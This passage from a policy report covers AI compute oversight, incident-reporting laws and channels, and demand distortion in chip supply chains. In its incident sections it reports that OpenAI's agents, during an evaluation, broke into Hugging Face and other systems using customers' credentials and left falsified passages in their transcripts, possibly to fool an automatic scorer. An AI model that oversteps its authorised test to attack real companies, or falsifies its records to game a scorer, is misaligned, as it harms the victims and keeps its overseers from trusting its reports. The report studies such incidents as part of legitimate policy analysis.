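The legal risk of a reporting duty also depends on whether a provider must search for information or only report what it already knows. Private companies can search their own systems without breaching the Fourth Amendment, but a search can count as the government's if the government compels it. One appeals court held that Google was not acting for the government when it scanned files for images of child abuse, because the law required it to report such images but not to search for them. By this reasoning, a duty to report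 known training runs is less likely to breach the Fourth Amendment than a duty to scan every customer's work.

The First Amendment also limits the government's power to make companies speak. Courts generally allow rules that require companies to disclose factual, uncontroversial information, as long as the rules are not too burdensome. Requiring a count of chip-hours should meet that test, but requiring a provider's opinion about whether a model could help hackers might not, which was a weakness of the January 2024 proposal.

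Lu also argues that forcing a provider to write software that breaks its own encryption would be compelled speech. Apple made a similar argument in 2016, when the FBI wanted it to bypass an iPhone's security, but the FBI got into the phone another way before the courts resolved the dispute. Some scholars reply that the First Amendment does not protect code that merely performs a function.

These objections are much stronger against a government that wants to read customers' data than against Egan and Heim's basic scheme, which relies on identities and billing records. They are also most useful to American customers, since foreigners outside the United States generally have weaker claims under the Fourth Amendment. Lu acknowledges that the records that are easiest to collect legally may reveal little about whether a model is dangerous.

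### Confidentiality and encrypted computing

Even billing records can reveal a developer's plans to its competitors. Heim and colleagues suggest that providers report to the government only when they have reasonable grounds to suspect a violation, except where the law requires notice of every large run. This would protect most customers, but it would leave more decisions to the providers, which have a commercial interest in keeping those customers.

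Foreign customers have an additional concern about their data going to the United States. European courts have twice struck down arrangements for transferring personal data there because the arrangements did not protect Europeans' privacy well enough. Heim and colleagues propose that a provider could report a customer from an allied country to that country's own government, which would then share some information with the US government.

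Amazon, Microsoft and Google also sell confidential computing, which keeps data encrypted or isolated even while a chip is processing it, so the provider can't inspect the customer's code or training data. The provider still knows how many chips the customer rented and for how long, so it can estimate the total amount of computation.

The same technology could let developers prove more about their work. For example, the hardware could issue a signed statement that a developer had run a certain safety test, without revealing the model. According to Heim and colleagues, nobody had fully validated such methods in commercial use as of 2024.

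### Developers beyond a provider's reach

Customers who dislike these checks can move to a provider in a country without them. Egan and Heim warn that if the United States acted alone, it could lose business and see less of what developers do. They propose an international body like the one that sets standards against money laundering. Heim and colleagues add that the United States and its allies could withhold advanced chips from countries that refuse to take part, although this might encourage those countries to buy chips elsewhere. The November 2026 rule uses similar leverage by applying American requirements to foreign data centres with American technology.

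Provider reporting is harder to apply to developers that own their data centres. When Google or Meta trains a model on its own machines, it would be reporting on itself. Amazon's stake in Anthropic creates a milder conflict of interest. Heim and colleagues suggest government inspections, a whistleblower scheme and rules to keep compute providers independent enough of their customers. Egan and Heim propose paying whistleblowers a reward.

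Biden's order tried to cover these companies by requiring owners of very large computing clusters to report the clusters even if they didn't rent them out. The threshold was 10²⁰ operations a second, or about 100,000 H100s at the peak speed used above. A company with 40,000 H100s would have been below the threshold but could still have completed a training run of 10²⁶ operations in about three months.

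## Duties and channels for reporting incidents

Most laws on AI incidents require developers to report to a government. Companies that want to warn each other usually depend on contracts and voluntary agreements, so a state emergency agency may hear about an attack before the cloud provider whose machines the attacker used does.

### What the laws require

The EU's AI Act covers "serious incidents", in which an AI system leads to a death, serious harm to health, property or the environment, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, or a breach of laws that protect fundamental rights. Developers of the most powerful general-purpose models can meet their duties by following a voluntary Code of Practice, which adds exact deadlines. California, New York and Illinois require reports of "critical safety incidents", a much narrower category.

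| Rule | Who must report | What counts | Deadline | Recipient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, general-purpose models | Developers of models with systemic risk | Serious incidents | Without undue delay | The EU's AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities |
| EU Code of Practice | Developers of such models that signed the code | Serious incidents, including serious cybersecurity breaches | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm; 5 days for a cybersecurity breach | The same |
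| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | Companies that supply AI for uses such as hiring or credit | Serious incidents | Normally 15 days; less for deaths and critical infrastructure | National market surveillance authority |
| California's SB 53 | Frontier developers | Critical safety incidents | 15 days; 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | Office of Emergency Services; in urgent cases, a suitable authority such as the police |
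| New York's RAISE Act | Frontier developers | Critical safety incidents | 72 hours; 24 hours in urgent cases | An office in the Department of Financial Services |
| Illinois' SB 315 | Frontier developers | Critical safety incidents | 72 hours; 24 hours in urgent cases | Emergency management agency and Attorney General |

California's law took effect in January 2026. New York's takes effect on 1 January 2027, as does Illinois', which the governor signed on 6 July 2026, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*. The three laws share a template. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) lists a compulsory independent audit among the few features that Illinois added.

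Summaries of these laws differ on who must report. Davis Wright Tremaine's *California enacts AI frontier model disclosure law* (2025) describes California's duty as applying to large developers, those with annual revenue above $500 million. The official digest in the California Legislature's *California SB 53* applies it to any frontier developer, meaning one whose model took more than 10²⁶ operations to train. According to the digest, members of the public can also report a critical safety incident, so a cloud provider or a victim may tell the state about one but has no duty to do so.

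None of the three state laws appears to require a developer to tell its suppliers about an incident, or a supplier to tell the developer. European law goes a little further. A company that uses a high-risk AI system and identifies a serious incident must immediately tell the system's provider, and then the authorities. But the provider may be a software firm that built a hiring tool on another company's model, and the rule doesn't require the firm to pass the warning on to the model's developer. The provider of a high-risk system must also agree in writing with its suppliers on the information and help they will give, but the parties decide what that includes.

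Under the Code of Practice, developers help other companies and users report serious incidents by telling them which channels exist. A cloud platform can use these channels to send a warning about Claude or GPT, but this provision does not require it to.

Older laws contain clearer duties for suppliers. Under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation, a company that processes personal data on a customer's behalf must tell the customer about a breach without undue delay. The NIS2 directive on cybersecurity requires cloud and data-centre companies to notify customers, where appropriate, of significant incidents that are likely to disrupt service. These duties probably would not cover an accelerator that corrupts a training run without raising an error.

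### Whether OpenAI had to report the Hugging Face breach

Arnold and Llerena (2026), in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, tested the American definition on the July 2026 breach, in which OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during an evaluation. Their article for the Institute for Law and AI, a research organisation, argues that the state laws arguably did not require a report. All three laws define a critical safety incident in the same way, as one of four events:

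- somebody gains access to a frontier model's weights, alters them or steals them, and this leads to death or injury;
- a catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm;
- the developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or injury;
- a model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to elicit such behaviour, and in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

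The laws define a catastrophe as more than 50 people dead or seriously hurt, or more than $1 billion in damage. The breach injured nobody and its cost was far below $1 billion, so deception is the only remaining ground on which the laws could require a report.

When Arnold and Llerena wrote in July, nobody outside OpenAI knew whether the agents had tried to hide what they were doing. Researchers from METR and Redwood Research later found falsified passages in the agents' transcripts, which strengthens the case for a report. OpenAI could still argue that the agents were trying to fool an automatic scorer, and that a scorer does not count as a developer's monitoring under the law.

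The exception for tests would probably not have helped OpenAI. Arnold and Llerena point out that its evaluation was designed to elicit hacking of set targets in a closed environment, not an attack on a real company.

Arnold and Llerena consider catastrophic risk the hardest part of the definition to satisfy. The routes to catastrophe listed in California's law include a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight and a model that evades its developer's control, and both fit what happened. But the law also requires a material risk of mass casualties or a billion-dollar loss, and copying four private code repositories did far less harm than that. A regulator could argue that 700 agents cooperating in an unplanned attack showed that the risk had risen. OpenAI could reply that any improvement in a model's abilities raises the risk slightly. So Arnold and Llerena's conclusion still holds, though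 less firmly than when they reached it.

A report would have added little in any case. Only California's law was in force, and its deadline would have been 4 August, 15 days after OpenAI's discovery on 20 July and two weeks after OpenAI had announced its role. Reports under the law include the date, a short description, the reason the event qualifies and whether it involved the developer's internal use of a model. According to Davis Wright Tremaine, California can pass reports to the governor, the legislature, other state agencies and the federal government. That list does not include companies such as Modal, whose customer's machine the agents had used.

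The European code fits the attack better because it names cyberattacks among the serious breaches that a developer must report within five days. People could disagree about whether this breach was "serious" enough, but they would not have to decide whether a model had been deceptive.

Arnold and Llerena want US incident-reporting laws to cover events that are unexpected, that reveal advanced abilities in areas such as hacking, or that expose failures of safety and security. They think a legislature can define incidents broadly if the required report is short, and keep a narrower definition for more burdensome disclosures. They would also let agencies adjust the definition and investigate incidents. For some events, they would accept a slower timetable so that engineers can deal with the problem before writing it up.

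### The Frontier Model Forum

The industry prefers narrow duties. The Frontier Model Forum, an association of leading AI companies, warns that broad definitions of an incident could bury serious reports under trivial ones. This warning should be treated with some caution because the Forum's members would have to comply with any reporting duty, but regulators in other fields have had the same problem.

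The Frontier Model Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (May 2026) proposes a distinction between three activities that people often confuse. It defines information sharing as a continuous, usually voluntary exchange among companies, researchers and governments, in which everyone both gives and receives information. Incident reporting is a formal notice to an authority after a defined event, and the information normally flows one way. Incident response is containing and recovering from an incident while it is still going on.

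By these definitions, OpenAI's late discovery was mainly a failure of incident response. A report to a state would have connected OpenAI's and Hugging Face's evidence only if an official had noticed that they matched and called both companies.

The forum's sharing agreement dates from March 2025. Anthropic, Amazon, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI piloted it. They can share information about weaknesses in models (such as jailbreaks), threats to models (such as particular attackers and their methods), and model capabilities that could cause large-scale harm. A company that receives the information may use it only for safety and security, for example to improve its monitoring or prepare for a similar attack, and not to build a better product.

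Amazon and Anthropic both belong, so they have an existing channel for comparing what they know about someone who attacks Claude through both Bedrock and Anthropic's own API. Neither has to use it, and their customer contracts may still prevent them from sharing prompts.

The agreement has no category for a batch of faulty accelerators or a corrupted training run. The six companies also don't include Nvidia, Hugging Face or the smaller hosting firms through which an attack may pass. The forum reports that the first year brought concrete improvements in its members' safety and security, but doesn't say how many warnings were exchanged or give an example of one that stopped an attack. It plans to admit more frontier AI companies and to explore sharing with governments.

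### The draft SAFE exchange

A draft published on 4 August 2026, about three weeks after the attack on Hugging Face ended, proposed a much broader channel called the Shared AI Findings Exchange (SAFE). SAFE would collect confidential reports of AI security incidents and near misses, analyse them and recommend safeguards. Members of the Open Secure AI Alliance, including Nvidia, Hugging Face and CrowdStrike, wrote the draft, according to the Linux Foundation's *Proposing the SAFE Working Group* (2026).

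Members could include cloud and tool providers, AI developers, companies that deploy models, independent researchers and operators of critical infrastructure. Government agencies could attend as observers, with no control. According to Axios' *Tech companies propose tracking rogue AI agents* (2026), members' main duties would include reporting any case in which an AI system enters another company's systems without permission, exposes confidential information, or keeps probing a live target after its operator suspects it has no authority to do so. They would also report some near misses and preserve the prompts, the agents' actions and the credentials involved.

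The deadlines are short. A member would:

- warn affected organisations as soon as possible, and tell customers about a credible data exposure within 72 hours, according to Cybersecurity Dive;
- send SAFE a confidential first report within four business days;
- publish a preliminary account within 30 days, where appropriate;
- describe its repairs within 90 days.

This draft comes closest to requiring suppliers and developers to tell each other about incidents, because the warning goes to the affected company as well as to a central body. It also avoids the argument about deception by stating that "Intent does not determine whether an event is reportable." A developer could not withhold a report on the grounds that its agents had mistaken a real company for part of a test.

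The draft would have covered the files that OpenAI's agents created on Hugging Face with customers' credentials on 26 May, if OpenAI knew about them. It is less clear whether it would have covered the security alert of 27 June. If the alert had counted as a near miss, a first report would have been due on 2 July, a week before the agents reached Modal. But the staff who handled the alert decided that the test could continue, and people who see no reason to stop a test seldom think to report it to an outside body.

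The companies with the most relevant evidence have not joined the alliance. It lists more than 100 members, including Microsoft, Adobe, Dell and Mistral, but Google, Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI had still not joined in October, according to Tech.eu's *Nvidia defends open source AI alliance* (2026). Mark Weatherford, Nvidia's head of cybersecurity policy, said hundreds of companies were waiting for approval, but acknowledged that some members would ask whether sharing was best for their own business. The alliance also has a political purpose, since Weatherford said Nvidia wanted to "get in front of" the debate about regulating AI.

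SAFE was not operating in early September, when the Open Secure AI Alliance last described it. The alliance's *AI security has to be built in the open* still presented SAFE as a request for comments, and only the draft had been published.

### Other channels

On 16 September, OpenAI published its own rules for disclosing misbehaviour by its models, along with reports of six earlier incidents. It noted that the industry had no common standard, according to The Indian Express' *OpenAI discloses new AI misalignment incidents*. Any employee can now flag a case. OpenAI aims to publish simple cases within six business days and those that need a minor investigation within 12. Cases that involve third parties can take longer, according to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Discloses Six New AI Safety Incidents, Says Report*. There are good reasons to wait, such as an unfixed flaw in another company's product,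 but the public may therefore wait longest to learn about incidents that affect other companies.

OpenAI has a separate policy for flaws in suppliers' products, the *Outbound coordinated disclosure policy*. It directs staff to contact the vendor privately, usually through its security email address, and to check whether OpenAI uses the affected product. OpenAI may inform others without the vendor's consent in certain circumstances. The policy suits a case like JFrog's, where the flawed program had a known maker, but not a case where a customer's sandbox lacks a login, because there is no vendor to fix it.

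A flaw in an AI model can spread down the supply chain to dozens of products that use it. Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute and its partners have built an open-source platform for reporting such flaws and coordinating the response among developers, vendors and government agencies, according to the university's *CMU Researchers Help Close a Critical Security Gap Across AI Platforms*.

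President Trump's AI Action Plan of July 2025 also recommended an AI Information Sharing and Analysis Center, led by the Department of Homeland Security, to share AI security warnings among operators of critical infrastructure. Banks and electricity companies already have similar centres, where members pool warnings about attacks. The AI centre would be a natural place to report stolen model weights or a hacked cloud account, but not defective chips or garbled answers caused by a compiler.

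### What holds sharing back

A company that reports an incident creates evidence against itself, and SAFE has no formal protection for members that disclose damaging facts. Its supporters rely on security teams' existing habit of sharing information. Julien Soriano, a security executive at Nvidia, told Axios there had been "very little pushback", but the members he could speak for did not include the developers whose agents had broken out of their tests.

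The main American protection is the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015. It shields companies from lawsuits over sharing technical signs of an attack (cyber threat indicators) if they follow its rules, such as removing irrelevant personal data. It also exempts such exchanges between companies from antitrust law. The act lapsed in October 2025. Congress revived it that November until 30 January 2026, then extended it to 30 September 2026. Companies would struggle to build a permanent exchange on protection renewed for only months at a time.

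Even when in force, the act protects the sharing of data but not the conduct that the data reveals. Hugging Face could use it to share the server name and account name found in its logs. OpenAI could use it to share its agents' methods, but a victim could still sue over the attack. The act does not cover records of faulty GPUs, because worn circuits are not a cyber threat.

Antitrust law is also a bigger obstacle to sharing information about faults than about attacks. Competitors can exchange stolen passwords or hostile IP addresses without affecting prices, because these have little commercial value. But failure rates by chip model, repair times and spare capacity help companies set prices and negotiate, so two cloud providers that compared them would need legal advice, and perhaps an independent body to combine the figures first. The Frontier Model Forum had to build a legal framework for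 antitrust compliance before its members could share even safety information.

The definitions don't match either. Suppose an agent in a test uses another company's leaked password to read a few confidential files, doesn't try to hide this and causes no further harm.

| Rules | Does the event count? | Deadline | Who learns of it |
|---|---|---|---|
| State laws | Probably not, without deception | None | Nobody |
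| EU Code of Practice | Only if the breach is serious | 5 days | AI Office, perhaps national authorities |
| Frontier Model Forum | Members may share it if it fits a category | None | Other members |
| SAFE draft | Yes | As soon as possible for the affected company; 4 business days for SAFE | Affected company, SAFE |
| OpenAI's own rules | Probably | 6 or 12 business days, or longer if third parties are involved | The public |

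To comply with all of these reporting duties, a developer would have to make several decisions about one event, by different dates and for different readers. The forum adds that companies will share less if telling a competitor also triggers a formal report to a regulator.

Some reporting triggers depend on facts that no single company has. Before 20 July, neither Hugging Face nor OpenAI could have completed a form that required both the damage and the model that caused it. The same problem would arise if somebody used Claude on Bedrock to cause serious harm. The state laws put the duty to report on Anthropic, but Amazon may hold the prompts. California's deadline runs from the developer's discovery, so it would not start running until Amazon, the victim or the police told Anthropic what had happened.

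### Lessons from aviation and other industries

In *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*, Wei and Heim (2025) reviewed incident reporting in nine industries: nuclear power, aviation, pesticides, pharmaceuticals, cybersecurity, dams, rail, workplace safety and healthcare. They found that few systems both help an industry learn and punish those responsible, because people who expect a fine keep quiet. Industries that want both usually run a separate system for each.

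Aviation has the most admired voluntary reporting system. Pilots, air traffic controllers and others can report mistakes and near misses to the Aviation Safety Reporting System. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates American aviation, had NASA run the system. NASA has no power to punish an airline. It removes identifying details from reports, and with certain exceptions the FAA can't use a report to penalise the person who sent it. The FAA also consulted the industry early when designing the system. The system had received more than two million reports by 2023, or roughly 40,000 a year since it began in 1975.

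The Federal Railroad Administration copied the idea and also asked NASA to run it. Only 23 of about 800 American railroad companies joined, or about 3%, though they may have employed a larger share of railway workers. Some of them left because they thought the scheme was ineffective. The two schemes had very different results despite having the same neutral operator and a similar design. Wei and Heim attribute the failure to a lack of industry support.

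SAFE is modeled on NASA's aviation reporting system and copies its confidentiality and focus on learning, but it lacks two of that system's advantages. NASA's system gives people who report incidents some protection from the regulator, which SAFE does not. NASA's reports also come mostly from individuals describing what they saw, whereas SAFE would ask companies to submit evidence that their lawyers might prefer to withhold. Justin Boitano of Nvidia drew a comparison with flight recorders, which matter mainly in a different part of aviation, accident investigation. In the United States, the National Transportation Safety Board leads these investigations. It has no regulatory power and lets outside parties take part, and Wei and Heim note that companies cooperate partly because this gives them access to the findings. An AI developer and its cloud provider might open their logs to each other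 on similar terms.

Near misses deserve attention because they are common. In one hospital study that Wei and Heim cite, 82% of reported safety incidents harmed nobody and fewer than 1% caused major harm. A law that covers only deaths, injuries and vast losses would miss nearly all such evidence. The usual solution is to make reporting compulsory for severe harm and voluntary and non-punitive for everything else. Under that system, reporting the warnings at OpenAI in May and June would have been voluntary.

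Wei and Heim also found that information from several parts of a supply chain gives a fuller picture. One study estimated that 91% of collisions between aircraft and wildlife were reported to the FAA. Air traffic staff supplied 7% of the reports and added details to another 7% that others had already sent. Customers, however, tend to complain to whoever is closest. In a European Commission poll, 81% of people with a faulty product had told the shop or service provider, 26% the manufacturer and 10% a government agency. If AI users do the same, most complaints about a model on Bedrock will go to Amazon or to the company whose app contains it, and the developer will hear only those they pass on.

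The wording of a reporting duty matters as much as its reach. Some American states exempted encrypted data from their breach notification rules, and companies then failed to report cases in which thieves had also taken the encryption key. After states closed this gap, consumer complaints about data breaches fell by 13.1%. A rule on AI incidents that exempted tests, or harm on another company's platform, would encourage similar underreporting.

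Victims also need to know where to report an incident. The US Coast Guard runs a National Response Center that takes reports of everything from pollution to railway accidents and sends each one to the right agency. A similar center for AI could have taken the server and account names as soon as Hugging Face found them and asked every large developer to search its logs. Hugging Face would not have had to guess whose agents were involved.

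## How missing data distorts orders, investment and insurance

Chip makers and compute providers must decide how much to build long before they know how much computing power AI developers will use. A developer can estimate its needs from its own plans and its customers' traffic. But the company that makes its memory chips is several contracts away and mostly sees its immediate customer's orders, which can be a badly misleading guide to those needs.

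In the bullwhip effect, swings in orders grow as they pass from customers up a supply chain. Managers at Procter & Gamble coined the name after noticing that parents bought Pampers nappies at a fairly steady rate, while retailers' orders fluctuated and wholesalers' orders fluctuated more.

### Four causes

*Information Distortion in a Supply Chain* (Lee, Padmanabhan and Whang, 1997) begins with an imaginary buyer who faces steady demand, unlimited supply, no extra cost for placing an order, and a constant price. This buyer orders what it sold in the previous period, so its orders cause no distortion. Dropping any of these four conditions makes orders vary more than sales, even if every buyer acts rationally.

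Earlier research had put much of the blame on human error. In the "beer game", a classroom exercise in which players run a supply chain, people forget what they have already ordered and order it again. Lee and colleagues accept that this happens, but their result means that better training for managers won't solve the problem if contracts and information stay the same. Their examples come from groceries, cars and the computer industry of the 1990s, so the AI counterparts below are analogies.

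The first cause is forecasting from recent sales. A buyer that sells more than expected replaces what it sold and orders extra, because it expects the higher demand to last. A cloud provider whose accelerators fill up early might do the same. The chip designer could then treat the provider's extra order as real demand and add its own extra when it orders memory.

Shortages are the second cause. Suppose a supplier has 600 accelerators and three customers that each need 300. If the supplier divides the accelerators in proportion to orders and every customer orders what it needs, each gets 200. If one customer orders 600 instead, it gets the 300 it needs and the others get 150 each. If all three order 600, each gets 200 again, but the supplier now sees orders for 1,800 accelerators when its customers need 900.

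Orders also arrive in batches. Lee and colleagues mention manufacturers that received more than 70% of their monthly orders in the last week of the month. Data-centre capacity comes in much larger batches, since a provider has to build an electrical substation whole. A new generation of chips can also bunch orders together if many buyers wait for it and then order at once.

The last cause is changing prices, which encourage buyers to stock up while a product is cheap. A server maker that expects memory to cost more next quarter has reason to buy early, and its supplier may mistake the early order for growth in demand. Lee and colleagues noted that people already considered the market for DRAM, a computer's main memory, much more volatile than the market for computers.

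These causes reinforce each other. A cloud provider that sees demand surge may assume its competitors see the same, expect a shortage, and increase its order again.

### How fast the swings grow

Chen, Drezner and colleagues, in *The Bullwhip Effect*, a book chapter on a model they also published as an article in 2000, calculate how much the first cause contributes. A buyer wants enough stock, including goods on order, to cover average demand over the L periods it waits for a delivery. It estimates average demand from the last p periods. Each new period changes that average slightly, and the buyer adjusts its order:

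order = latest demand + (L/p) × (latest demand − demand that has just dropped out of the average).

If demand varies at random around a constant level, the two demand figures are independent. The variance of orders (their average squared distance from the mean), divided by the variance of demand, is then

(1 + L/p)² + (L/p)² = 1 + 2L/p + 2L²/p².

For a delivery time of 4 periods and an average over 8 periods, the ratio is 2.5. If three tiers of suppliers each forecast from the orders they receive, the ratios multiply to about 15.6. If all three can see the final customers' demand, the delivery times add up to 12 periods instead, and the ratio is 8.5. Sharing demand data therefore removes almost half of the variance but leaves a large bullwhip effect.

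Under the same rule, suppliers can misread a single lasting increase in demand. Suppose final customers' purchases rise from 100 units a quarter to 140 and stay there.

| Units per quarter | Before | First two years | Next two years | Two years after that |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Final demand | 100 | 140 | 140 | 140 |
| Orders from the first tier | 100 | 160 | 140 | 140 |
| Orders from the second tier | 100 | 190 | 130 | 140 |
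| Orders from the third tier | 100 | 235 | 100 | 145 |
| Orders from the third tier, if all tiers see final demand | 100 | 200 | 140 | 140 |

Orders to a memory maker supplying the third tier would more than double, then fall by 57%, even though final customers never bought fewer than 140 units. If the memory maker had built a factory to make 235 units, more than half of its capacity would be idle after two years.

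The formula gives a lower limit, which is exact if the buyer doesn't adjust its safety stock when its forecast errors change. The model also assumes that supply is unlimited and that buyers can return surplus goods for free, which accelerator buyers normally can't do.

The result also depends on other assumptions. If demand in each period closely resembles demand in the last, with a correlation of 0.9, the limit for one tier falls from 2.5 to about 1.9. If the buyer uses exponential smoothing, a common method that gives recent sales more weight, the limit rises to about 3.7 for forecasts of equal accuracy. It rises further if the buyer also estimates a growth trend, even when there is no trend, and planners in AI can hardly avoid estimating growth.

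Faster delivery can help more than shared data. If each tier's delivery time fell from 4 periods to 2, the ratio over three tiers would be about 4.3 without any data sharing. Averaging demand over 16 periods would have the same effect, but a forecast based on four years of sales would react much too slowly in a growing market.

### Why buyers overstate their needs

Suppliers can share records of past demand, but they depend on the buyer's forecast for future demand. A buyer that fears a shortage has a reason to exaggerate its forecast, because the supplier pays for unused capacity unless their contract says otherwise.

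Özer, Zheng and Chen tested this in a 2011 experiment. Leider, Keppler and colleagues repeated it with 90 participants at two universities (*Replication Report for “Trust in Forecast Information Sharing”*, 2023). In each round, a "manufacturer" learned roughly how many units customers would want and sent a "supplier" a forecast, which could be false. The supplier then paid 60 experimental dollars for each unit of capacity and received 75 for each unit it sold to the manufacturer, which resold it for 100.

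The manufacturer made 25 on every sale and paid nothing for idle capacity, so it always wanted the supplier to build more. The supplier gained 15 on each unit it sold and lost 60 on each unit it built but didn't sell. If it knew that demand was equally likely to be anywhere between 175 and 325, it would make the most money on average by building only 205 units.

Manufacturers who expected higher demand gave higher forecasts, and suppliers responded by building more. Both results held at both universities, even though the participants were anonymous and changed partners every round, so nobody could build a reputation. Standard economic theory instead predicts that the manufacturer's forecast will contain no information and that the supplier will ignore it.

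The forecasts were still too high. The line that Leider and colleagues fitted to the Cornell data implies that a manufacturer expecting demand of 100 reported about 180, and one expecting 250 reported about 287. Only near the maximum of 400 were reports close to the truth. Participants exaggerated most when demand was weak, which is when a supplier most needs an honest forecast. Suppliers discounted the reports, but not by enough. They built about 222 units in response to a report of 287, when 205 would have been best for them.

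The participants were students playing for modest sums, so the size of the exaggeration may not generalize to Nvidia's customers. Still, the experiment suggests that a supplier can learn something from a forecast that nobody can verify.

The theoretical study *Strategic Communication for Capacity Alignment with Pricing in a Supply Chain* finds that buyers can share useful forecasts truthfully only before the supplier has set both its capacity and its price. A buyer that exaggerates demand risks being charged more, but only while the price is still open.

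Lee and colleagues describe contracts that make it expensive for buyers to exaggerate their forecasts. In one common form, a buyer gives a forecast 18 weeks before delivery. It can change the figure by up to 30% four weeks later, and by up to 15% four weeks after that. The third figure is binding. A buyer that needs 600 units but first forecasts 1,500 would have to buy at least 890.

Suppliers can also ration goods by past purchases instead of current orders, as General Motors did with its dealers. This removes the benefit of a false order, but would be unfair to a new, fast-growing AI developer with few past purchases.

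### Orders for chip-making equipment

*An Empirical Analysis of Forecast Sharing in the Semiconductor Equipment Supply Chain* (Terwiesch, Ren and colleagues, 2005) examines how buyers and suppliers in the chip industry behave when they deal with each other for years. It covers 3,031 orders that one of the largest chip makers placed with 78 equipment suppliers between September 1999 and July 2001.

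The chip maker sent its suppliers forecasts, called "soft orders", for two or more years ahead. These had no legal force, and the chip maker usually made a firm order only three to six months before delivery. To deliver on time, a supplier had to start work on the soft order and risk the chip maker postponing or cancelling it. Only 53.2% of soft orders became firm.

The chip maker had a strong reason to ask for too much. Industry observers estimated that a delay in installing new capacity cost a chip factory more than $100,000 an hour. The average machine cost about $1.4 million, so one day's delay could cost more than the machine.

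Suppliers responded to unreliable forecasts by delivering late. They took longer when the chip maker had often changed delivery dates, and longer again when it had often cancelled. The effect of cancellations was greatest when the industry was busy and suppliers had other customers to serve. In an upturn, the estimated delay rose from 19.5 days with no recent cancellations to 91.2 days with a cancellation rate of 45%, or about 1.6 days per percentage point. In a downturn, it rose only from 7.6 days to 14.1. (The study's wording is ambiguous, but this reading fits its numbers.)

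The chip maker retaliated by cancelling more orders from suppliers that had delivered late. Terwiesch and colleagues estimated that each week of lateness raised the chance of cancellation by 19 percentage points, which is probably too high. They appear to have read a coefficient of 0.19 as a probability, which their type of statistical model doesn't allow. Converted properly, the coefficient implies an increase of about 5 points at the average cancellation rate, and this is per month of lateness because they measured lateness in months.

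In *Measuring Imputed Cost in the Semiconductor Equipment Supply Chain*, Cohen, Ho and colleagues inferred from a supplier's behaviour that it considered cancellation about twice as costly as late delivery, and holding finished equipment about three times as costly. The supplier therefore started work late, which defeated much of the purpose of sharing forecasts.

Buyers may forecast more honestly in a long relationship with a supplier because each side can punish the other later. According to *Sharing forecast information in a supply chain* (Ren, 2003), this works best when the industry is stable and the supplier can easily detect exaggeration. The AI computing industry is not stable, and a supplier will struggle to prove exaggeration when a developer can blame a cancelled order on a more efficient model.

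The chip maker in the Terwiesch study later began giving its suppliers ranges. A developer could, for example, tell a cloud provider that it will need between 50,000 and 100,000 accelerators next year. The provider could then build for the lower figure and reserve land and power for the higher one.

In that study, one very powerful buyer dominated, and each machine had only one possible supplier. Buyers of AI accelerators have often been in a weaker position. When chips are scarce, a seller can demand payment in advance, which discourages false orders better than the threat of late delivery does.

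### Evidence that the problem is smaller

Real supply chains often distort demand much less than the formula suggests. Bray and Mendelson (2012), in *Information Transmission and the Bullwhip Effect*, studied 4,689 public American companies between 1974 and 2008. About two-thirds had purchases that varied more than their sales. The average increase was 15.8% of the variability in demand, and the median was 6.7%. The example with a ratio of 2.5 implies an increase of 150%. The average increase fell by a third between the first two decades of the study and the later years.

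*In Search of the Bullwhip Effect*, by Cachon, Randall and Schmidt, found that most American retail and manufacturing industries did not show the effect. Companies sometimes smooth their orders, for example by building up stock before a busy season. The industry totals used in the paper can also hide the effect, because one company's high orders cancel out another's low ones. Orders probably cancel out less in AI, where a few companies buy a large share of the accelerators and may all increase their orders in the same year.

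Shared data may also save less money than its supporters expect. In Cachon and Fisher's 2000 simulation of a supply chain, sharing retailers' stock data cut costs by 2.2% on average, while nearly halving delivery times cut them by 21%. But the supplier already knew the general pattern of demand and lacked only the latest figures. A company planning a data centre in 2026 does not know what demand will look like in 2029, so a truthful forecast could be worth considerably more to it.

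### AI computing in 2025 and 2026

Public forecasts of AI demand have changed greatly. In November 2025, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, put its computing commitments at about $1.4 trillion over eight years. By February 2026, OpenAI was reportedly giving investors a target of about $600 billion by 2030.

Spread evenly, these figures come to $175 billion and roughly $120 billion a year. But the two totals cover different periods, and OpenAI probably expected its spending to rise each year, so the early years of the first plan may have looked much like the second. Without seeing the contracts, an outsider can't tell whether OpenAI cancelled anything.

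Memory makers had to plan around similar uncertainty. In October 2025, OpenAI announced letters of intent with Samsung and SK Hynix, and a target of 900,000 wafers of DRAM a month. A letter of intent resembles a soft order because it signals a plan but doesn't normally oblige the buyer to purchase. Two months later, with memory scarce, the American maker Micron said it would stop selling memory under its consumer brand, Crucial, to supply larger customers.

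The memory shortage is well documented, but the role of exaggerated orders in it is an inference. AI servers do need a great deal of memory, but some buyers may also have ordered from two suppliers and planned to cancel one order, as the theory predicts. Measuring this would require comparing orders with deliveries and use across several companies, and no AI developer or cloud provider appears to have published its forecasts beside its eventual purchases.

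Investors can see each cloud company's capital spending but not whether two companies are building for the same customer. Only the customer knows how much capacity it needs in total.

Binding contracts solve part of this problem. Anthropic's minimum commitments to Google and Amazon total $224.5 billion. Spread evenly over their remaining terms, they come to about $26 billion a year while both contracts are running. In the first half of 2026, Anthropic's entire computing bill was about $18 billion at an annual rate. The two suppliers therefore have good evidence that Anthropic expects to grow, because it will lose a lot of money if it doesn't.

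A commitment like this moves the cost of a wrong forecast from the supplier to the developer, but it doesn't make the forecast correct. If the developer can't pay, the supplier still bears the cost of the empty data centre.

Amazon's and Google's stakes in Anthropic may give them a closer view of its finances and a reason to provide enough capacity. But a supplier's stake in its customer doesn't make the customer pay for idle machines. In October 2025, AMD instead gave its customer OpenAI the right to buy up to 160 million AMD shares almost for free, in stages that depend partly on how many AMD chips OpenAI deploys. OpenAI gains from the chips it takes, and as a shareholder it would bear part of the cost if AMD built too many.

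### The life of an accelerator in the accounts

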